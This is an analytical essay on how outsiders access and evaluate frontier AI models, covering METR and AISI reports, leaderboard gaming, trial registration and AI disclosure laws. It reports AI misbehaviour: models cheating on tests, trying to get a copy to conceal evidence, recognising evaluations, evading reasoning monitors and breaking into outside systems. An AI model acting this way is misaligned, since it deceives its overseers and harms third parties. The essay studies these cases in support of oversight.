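A model's internals can show how it produces an answer, but the reason it learned to do so usually lies in its training. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that, without the training data, it was hard to know whether a model had copied a worrying behaviour from the data or arrived at it by generalising. They also describe a researcher who guessed wrong, attributing a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback and learning after publication that it had received no such training.

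Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the weights. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives examples of research that this makes possible. Researchers used Olmo 3's training data to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models appear to have improved more than they have. Others checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Ai2 is promoting its own approach, but outsiders could hardly have done the first study without the data.

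The leading closed developers did not share their training data in 2024, and Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that many would. Companies may fear what an audit would find, as well as lawsuits and competitors. When researchers audited LAION-5B, a public collection used to train image generators, they found racist material and images of child sexual abuse. Secrecy protects a company from such discoveries, although it is right to keep these images from the public. A company could answer many questions without releasing its data by documenting where the data came from and how it was filtered.

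### Health advice that leaves no record

The researcher could not learn from any of this whether real customers encountered more hidden mistakes after the update. She would need usage logs, and Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers shared no information about usage trends. Companies have since begun to publish some studies of their own, including one by Anthropic on how people ask Claude for personal guidance, but the companies choose what these studies count.

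The gap is especially serious for medical advice. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice. It also describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain. They couldn't retrieve the conversation and wrote that they would never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him. The paper says he was "following advice" from ChatGPT, but his doctors couldn't establish that.

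A doctor's advice goes into a medical record, and reports of a drug's side effects accumulate until someone notices a pattern. An exchange with a commercial chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the company, and DeVerna and colleagues say that no AI company gives researchers an interface for studying such exchanges. They conclude that harm from these exchanges leaves no record outside the platform. This is a little too strong for individual cases, since a patient who still has the conversation can show it to a doctor, but it is much closer to the truth when the question is how often chatbots give dangerous advice.

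DeVerna and colleagues recommend that users get a right to their own health conversations, that companies report harmful exchanges the way drug makers report side effects, and that independent researchers get continuing access to the systems people actually use. They describe the harms as "invisible by choice rather than necessity" because platforms could adopt most of these proposals now.

Companies could report the exchanges that their systems flag, but logs record the advice, not what happened to the patient. If a chatbot tells someone that their chest pain is harmless and they then have a heart attack, the company may never learn about it, and the hospital may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Measuring the harm would require linking conversations to medical records, which would intrude on privacy much more than reading either alone.

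Harrington and Vermeulen suggest letting users donate their conversations, which would avoid some of these limits on access. They report that data collected independently of social media companies proved more reliable than data the companies supplied. A study could also ask donors for permission to see their medical records. People who volunteer may differ from other users, so donated conversations would be better for discovering kinds of harm than for estimating how common those harms are. A legal right of access might produce a more representative sample, but DeVerna and colleagues warn that large platforms have fallen well short of what European access rules require.

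### Models that outsiders can't use

*Model access for third-parties* proposes that developers give outside safety researchers access to the same models as their own staff, which it calls "model access parity". Outsiders can't test models they can't use, and the paper predicts that the best public models will lag about three to six months behind the best internal ones.

The post focuses mainly on using models to do research, and it argues that a fixed delay will matter more as progress speeds up. In the forecast it uses, the best internal model at one point makes software research 2.8 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. Later, the speedups are 84 times and 9 times. The post acknowledges that this probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will do many kinds of work that benefit less from AI. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but the argument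 depends only on progress accelerating.

Access for studying models raises a different problem. If a company uses a model internally for months, its staff can learn how it misbehaves while outsiders are still testing an older one. A commenter on the post argued that access for studying models is about as important as access for using them in research, and that outsiders need to be able to fine-tune the models and examine their internals as well as use them early.

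The post predicted that safeguards on public models would not be much of an obstacle, but several commenters said they already were one. One said safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for research on controlling untrustworthy models. Another, who works on strategy, reported being blocked "reasonably often" during about five days of using Anthropic's Fable. These are anecdotes from people who would benefit from better access, but they describe a real conflict, because research on dangerous behaviour can look like an attempt to cause it.

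Governments can also decide who has access to a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively barred everyone but US nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. During the ban, a British university could not have studied them even if Anthropic had wanted it to. A newer version, Fable 5.2, has since gone on public sale, so wide release has not so far ended with that generation, which the post had warned might happen.

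Equal access for everyone on the post's list would be hard to defend. The list includes evaluators, universities, grant-makers and groups working on brain uploading, and each additional organisation gives thieves another target. The post concedes that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit. A small group would be safer, but it would leave the public dependent on a few evaluators who need to stay on good terms with the developer.

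### What downloadable models can and can't replace

Anyone with enough computing power can inspect, alter and retrain an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer lets people download. A researcher could keep every version of such a model and compare them years later without risking a ban. This is partly why, as Longpre and colleagues found, so much outside research in 2024 used Meta's Llama 2. But Llama 2's licence still had conditions, including one that ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

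In 2023, researchers complained to Bucknall and Trager that the best downloadable models lacked some of the abilities they wanted to study, such as keeping track of what *x* and *y* stood for in a conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, and the open models did it badly. That complaint is much weaker now. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable models were only about three months behind the best public closed ones in December 2026.

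Open and closed models with similar abilities can still behave differently. How often an agent hides its mistakes depends on how its developer trained it, so two agents with the same coding score could differ greatly. Some findings about open models do carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were designed on an open model. Anyone with black-box access can check whether such an attack works on a closed model by trying it, but an explanation of why an open model conceals mistakes is much harder to check on a closed one.

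Open weights also don't fix the shortage of usage data, and may make it worse. When people run a model on their own computers, no company has the logs, so DeVerna and colleagues' problem can't be solved centrally. The developer also can't take back a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous, though it can change or withdraw one it runs itself.

### Giving researchers only the access they need

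Developers limit access to prevent misuse and to protect their business, and the two reasons are hard to separate. OpenAI gave both reasons for not publishing details of GPT-4's size or training. Bucknall and Trager think that even a model's size can be sensitive, because it gives competitors a target. They also note that people can cheaply improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers, so even ordinary black-box access can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities.

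Under a proposal called *structured access*, researchers would work through a controlled system that allows only what their study needs. Most people would get a basic interface, while trusted researchers could fine-tune the model or examine its internals under a confidentiality agreement. A board independent of the developer's own research could decide who qualifies. Confidentiality might prevent researchers from publishing results that depend on sensitive details.

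Researchers can sometimes test a model without seeing it. Casper and colleagues describe one scheme in which the developer gives the researcher a mock model and mock data. The researcher writes and debugs her test on these, then the developer runs it on the real model and data and returns the results. For work that needs more freedom, auditors could use a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

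These systems are hard to design. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small part of the weights may be harmless, while some calculations that never reveal the weights directly could let someone reconstruct them. Because a developer could use that risk as an excuse to refuse an awkward request, Casper and colleagues want someone to settle such disputes. Bucknall and Trager asked researchers who study model internals how much they could do without seeing the actual numbers, and the researchers disagreed.

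Developers may build much of this for their own benefit. A commenter on the access proposal argued that as models become more valuable, companies will want to rely less on trusting their employees and will need interfaces that are safe even if they hire a spy. The same interfaces would make outside access cheaper and less risky. Researchers would still have to check that they were testing the right system, because a research interface might run a slightly different model from the one customers use. They could do this by giving both models the same tasks.

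## External evaluations and the selection of what assessors see

The outsiders with the best access to frontier models are usually evaluators whom the developers invite. METR studies whether AI agents can complete long tasks and whether they might act against their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Both have tested models before release, and METR has also seen companies' internal information.

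External evaluators' reports are some of the best evidence about frontier models, but developers can influence what goes into them. Suppose the company with the coding agent invites an evaluator to measure how often the agent hides that it has broken an instruction. The company picks the evaluator, supplies a version of the agent, and decides how long the testing lasts and whether the safeguards stay on. It also chooses which internal questions to answer, and it may have the right to approve the text. Any of these decisions could change what the public learns without altering the scores.

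### Who gets invited

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three, which METR wrote without any company's involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

The list shows that METR has published most about companies that were willing to cooperate. A company that expects a bad result has more reason not to invite an evaluator. But the list doesn't show that any developer turned METR away, since METR may not have had time for more evaluations.

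An evaluation that a company cancels may leave no public trace. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the project by a codename. This secrecy is a reasonable way to protect an unreleased product, but it would also conceal a test that a developer stopped halfway.

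METR made it even easier for companies to leave its pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

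Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot silently. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently read its own results and then withdraw. Readers can't tell whether four companies started the exercise or five. The company with the worst results would have had the most reason to leave, though perhaps nobody would have joined such an untried arrangement without the option to withdraw silently.

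### Which model, for how long, and with which safeguards

Evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one customers get. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. According to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026), OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity help.

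Four days is a short time to test an agent that works for hours on one task. In AISI's hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to succeed, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, but if each takes 42.6 hours, four days allow only two rounds, so they can correct a mistake in their set-up only once.

Results also depend on how much computing an agent may use. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes an agent's measured ability and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. An evaluator with little computing will therefore tend to underestimate an agent. Developers provide some of METR's computing by giving it free use of their models.

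Assessors learn different things from testing a model with its safeguards on and with them off. If a model fails to break into a network with its safeguards on, it may lack the skill, or it may have refused. With the safeguards off, a failure is better evidence that the model lacks the skill, but a success doesn't show that an ordinary customer could get the same help. METR (2026) had access to both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

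### What the developer tells the evaluator

OpenAI also let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can reveal things that the answer omits, such as when a coding agent reports that it has finished a task after writing in its reasoning that it skipped the difficult part.

Assessors can learn some facts only from the company, such as whether it trained the model on the model's own written reasoning. Such training could teach the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. In 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about such facts for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning weren't misleading.

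A completed checklist contains only the company's own statements, which METR usually can't check against the training records. It is still better than nothing, because a false written answer would be harder to excuse later than silence. Asking can also help the company, as in a later review where METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

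### Who approves the text

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had disclosed the same condition in November 2025 for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was meant to catch confidential material, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

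OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR's assurance that OpenAI changed no conclusions is valuable, but it covers only what METR wrote. An evaluator who knows a company's lawyers will read the draft may leave out a sentence that would start an argument.

Readers can judge redactions better if they know what kind of material is missing. Lucas Sato of METR explained in a forum comment that the redactions in METR's GPT-5 report covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of them affected the conclusions.

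Anthropic used a better method for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), giving METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. METR could compare them and say whether the redactions were appropriate, so the public didn't have to rely only on Anthropic's word.

In the pilot with four companies, METR controlled the public report. The companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report, and they received a draft only a week before publication. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note. These terms didn't become the norm for reports on single models. The GPT-5.6 Sol report, published after the pilot's assessment period, still needed OpenAI's approval.

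### When METR could not measure a model

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of roughly this form to the results:

$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, that chance is one half. If a model solves nearly everything except the longest tasks, a few results on those tasks largely determine $h$.

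GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
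| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. If a company had run the same test, it could have published only the figure that suited it and still described its method truthfully.

METR still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of others and couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but the external evaluation depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

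More access wouldn't have solved the problem of cheating, but METR would need it to find out whether a model has learned to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI had found and reported bad behaviour by the model, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. But if later models appear to behave better, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional evaluation before release can't determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

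### Zero Energy, tested with safeguards off

AISI reached a much firmer conclusion in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It tested the two models on a simulated company network that had stronger defences than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty.

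METR and AISI both had limited access, but this mattered less for AISI because a single success proves that a model can break into this network, while no number of clean tests can prove that a model isn't hiding something. AISI's result for the older GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker because the model failed every time. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

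AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses in public. The result is therefore most relevant to someone who has bypassed those safeguards, or to OpenAI's own staff if an agent escapes a test.

The network also had no security team watching it, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is fair for what the models can do once inside a network, but too strong for breaking in from outside, because the models started with part of that work done. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

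AISI published its result on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay probably made little difference, because OpenAI's system card had already put the model in the company's top category of cyber risk. But if AISI had disagreed with the system card, customers would have used the model for two weeks before they found out. AISI hasn't yet run the test on other companies' models, so the result can't show whether OpenAI's are unusually dangerous.

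### Publishing the best of 27 variants

Developers can also select among results on a public ranking, with no confidentiality agreement involved. On Chatbot Arena, a website that started in 2023, anyone can type in a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. On the scale it uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

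$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and didn't have to publish the scores they disliked. For January to March 2025, it traced 27 private variants to Meta, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

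To find out how much this helps, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 38-point lead means the higher-scoring model would win only about 55 percent of votes against the other, so a small advantage can move a model up many places when scores are close.

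The experiment shows that luck can change a ranking, but two pairs of models are too few to estimate the typical gain. Each copy's score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that is the usual 95 percent interval, the earlier best-of-$N$ calculation implies that the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points from luck alone, and real differences between variants would add to that.

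The paper's simulations don't establish the size of the gain. One passage gives about 100 points for testing 10 variants, while another gives about 50 points for testing 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same settings, because testing more variants should raise the expected best score. Singh and colleagues also didn't have the private scores of Meta's variants, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta gained.

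Private testing also gives a company more data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, they collected 19.4 percent of the site's prompts, up from 5.9 percent. They then trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, which raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but had little benefit on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

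The leaderboard's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that a provider who chose to submit more models wasn't treated better than one who submitted fewer. Cohere's experience partly supports them, since the company was able to enter four private variants once it tried. But it had learned of this option only after complaining to the operators about something else, and the option is of little use to competitors who don't know about it.

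Cohere competes on the leaderboard and thought the site was showing its model to too few users, so it had an interest in the outcome. This conflict of interest, which the paper discloses, doesn't affect the best-of-$N$ mathematics, but it is a reason for someone else to check the estimates of who received how much data.

In December 2024 the operators published a policy promising to sample models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues believe their questions were part of the reason. Large differences in sampling rates persisted in early 2025. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and allow each company perhaps three private variants at a time. A duty to publish can discourage testing, as it does in the disclosure models. That matters less here, because a company can still test its variants elsewhere and loses only the chance to hide its worst scores.

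### What an evaluator could lose

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It says that donations fund it and that its reports disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. But developers give it free use of their models and early access to unreleased ones, and they can withdraw both. An evaluator that published something unfair, or merely embarrassing, might not get access to the next model.

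METR is unusually frank about relying on strong working relationships with companies, and says this influenced the design of the pilot, including the option to leave silently. METR objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator might want those comparisons.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That would be good editing if METR treated flattering claims the same way. If METR cut weak criticism but kept weak praise, the report would be biased even if every sentence were accurate.

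One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably true for a single evaluation, because a developer can usually release a model without METR evaluating it. But companies that want governments to trust them also benefit from an evaluator known for its independence, and METR would be less useful to them if it never criticised anyone.

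AISI is part of a government department, so it doesn't depend on donations. But it describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations, so it also has reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Findings that developers would not have chosen

Developers' cooperation hasn't prevented evaluators from publishing criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. The survey Anthropic relied on, about its own use of the model, was too small and gave respondents too few options. Anthropic's summary also counted a missing answer as a "no".

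METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because later tests, including its own, suggested that the model couldn't do such research. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR wrote an updated review. METR also published its original review and told readers to start with it, so the criticism stayed public despite the revision.

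AISI has also published unflattering results. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on. AISI also reported a failure of its own, in which AI agents in one of its routine tests took sustained action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

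These cases show that developer-assisted evaluations are not only publicity. They can't show how much criticism companies prevented, because in all of them the criticism became public. They were also fairly mild in one respect, since METR disputed Anthropic's evidence but not its conclusion that the risk was very low. A much harder test of an evaluator's independence would be reporting, based on secret information and just before a planned launch, that a model was too dangerous to release.

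### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with complete editorial freedom could get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the coding agent hides a broken instruction in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but only 1 percent of tasks that it takes for tests. If it recognises a share $q$ of the evaluator's tasks, the measured rate will be

$$r = q \times 1\% + (1-q) \times 5\%.$$

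When $q$ is 0.6, the evaluator measures 2.6 percent, about half the true rate. Running 10,000 tasks would make that figure very precise but would not correct the error. If the next version recognises 90 percent of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1.4 percent, and the agent appears to have improved although it treats customers exactly as before.

There is growing evidence that models can recognize when they are being evaluated. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and took steps to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more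 signs of knowing it was in an evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it. GPT-5.6 Sol showed this awareness and still cheated openly. But evaluators can no longer assume that test awareness and behaviour are unrelated. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was over evaluation awareness, which it thought might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested that there could be more.

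METR recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness and disguised reasoning more deeply. More realistic tests would help for a while, though a capable model may learn to recognise those too. Comparing how an agent behaves in tests and in real use would be a more direct check, but the evaluator would need the developer's usage logs.

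## What changes when disclosure is required or protected

A developer can refuse an evaluator's request for its usage logs, but it can't lawfully refuse a government with the power to demand them. Legislators have only recently begun to create such powers for frontier AI. The best evidence of what disclosure rules change comes from medicine, which has had them for much longer.

### Heart trials before and after registration

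Researchers who test a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and much else. If they choose the main measure afterwards, they can make a useless drug look good. By the usual statistical standard, a drug with no effect has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to help on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is

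$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40.$$

Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the problem is still serious. Registration makes this harder by requiring researchers to enter the trial in a public database and name its main outcome in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had been registered before publication, but none of the 30 earlier ones had.

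| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials that reported a benefit fell from 57 percent before 2000 to 8 percent afterward. (The early trial that found harm tested the heart-rhythm drugs in Holman and Bruner's case.) Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to make that measure the main one, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

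Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that this is not a controlled experiment. Every trial in the sample switched to registration at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods, and 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or donated drugs, which would normally make good results more likely.

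Their data give other reasons for caution. Seven of the earlier papers didn't name a main outcome. Even if all seven reported a benefit, 10 of the other 23 (43 percent) did too. Some of those 23 may have swapped outcomes without telling readers, but nobody can check. Five of the earlier trials found that the treatment reduced deaths overall, while Kaplan and Irvin list one such trial after 2000 in their table and none in their text. These numbers are very small, but registration doesn't explain the difference well, because researchers can't easily redefine death. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they can only have registered after the project began.

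The 8 percent figure may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28 percent, favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall in the heart trials, but these data can't show how much.

### Registering an AI test in advance

To register a test of its coding agent, a company would have to state beforehand which version it would test, on which tasks, how many times and with how much computing power. It would also have to define concealment and say which figure was the main result. The way cheating was counted made a huge difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company registered a rule for counting cheating, it would have to report the figure that the rule produced.

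A registry would also show outsiders that a test exists. In the disclosure models, that alone makes silence much more suspicious.

AI tests are harder to register honestly than drug trials because they are quick and easy to run in secret. A developer can run a test tonight and register it tomorrow if it likes the result, which nobody could do with a five-year heart trial. One solution would be for an outsider to write new tasks after the company registers its plan. The company could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that it couldn't later substitute a better-behaved version unnoticed. If a public entry would reveal an unreleased product, a regulator could keep the plan sealed until launch.

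Registration shouldn't prevent researchers from reporting surprises. No one would have registered a test for whether OpenAI's model would spend money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. A researcher can still publish such a finding and say it wasn't planned. But a registry wouldn't help with questions that no company chooses to investigate.

### What the AI laws make visible

Three sets of rules matter most for frontier developers, and one of them has not yet taken effect.

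| Rules | What the public sees | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data, and sometimes summaries of safety documents | Technical documents, safety reports, serious incidents and, on demand, the model |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
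| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Registrations and incident reports |

The EU AI Act gives a regulator the most power. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice or by other means. The code lets signatories publish summaries instead of full safety documents, and leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties and demand access to models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

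SB 53 relies more on publication. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented it as a way to put the California Report's recommendations into law. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to weigh the public's interest in a trade secret before redacting it, whereas the voluntary promises discussed in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) let companies withhold commercial information only if revealing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society.

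SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Grossman's argument that buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence depends on such a ban, so the rule could make what a company leaves out more informative. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company whose coding agent regularly deletes files and conceals the deletions could obey the law without ever publishing how often this happens.

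New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet, though some headlines suggest that it is. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that large developers must register by the same date. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. New York also allows redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the European maximum is 3 percent of yearly sales. A company that sells $10 billion a year could therefore be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, less than an hour's sales, for a first violation in New York.

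Employees can sometimes reveal what these documents leave out, but SB 53 mainly protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who works on the coding agent's speed and finds evidence of concealment may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but a company can legally hide many worrying results.

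### What has happened since the laws took effect

Before these laws, governments depended mostly on companies' promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed protections stronger than a certain standard. Google DeepMind said only that it "aims to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed an unmitigated material risk.

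The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

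The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, are the clearest sign that legal powers can produce more disclosure than goodwill can. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

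By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the companies answer fully, the Commission will know how many cases OpenAI's published list represents, but the public may not.

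*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. So the companies have answered questions under the law, but there has been no finding that either broke it.

The AI Act's exemption for research is one obstacle. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the break-ins, because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion seems meant for planned trials, and no one planned for these agents to leave their test environments.

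The exemption makes sense for a university team that keeps its model on its own computers, but it is harder to defend for agents that broke into another company's servers. If it covers such cases, a developer could keep its most dangerous model in-house and avoid the duties that would apply if it sold the model.

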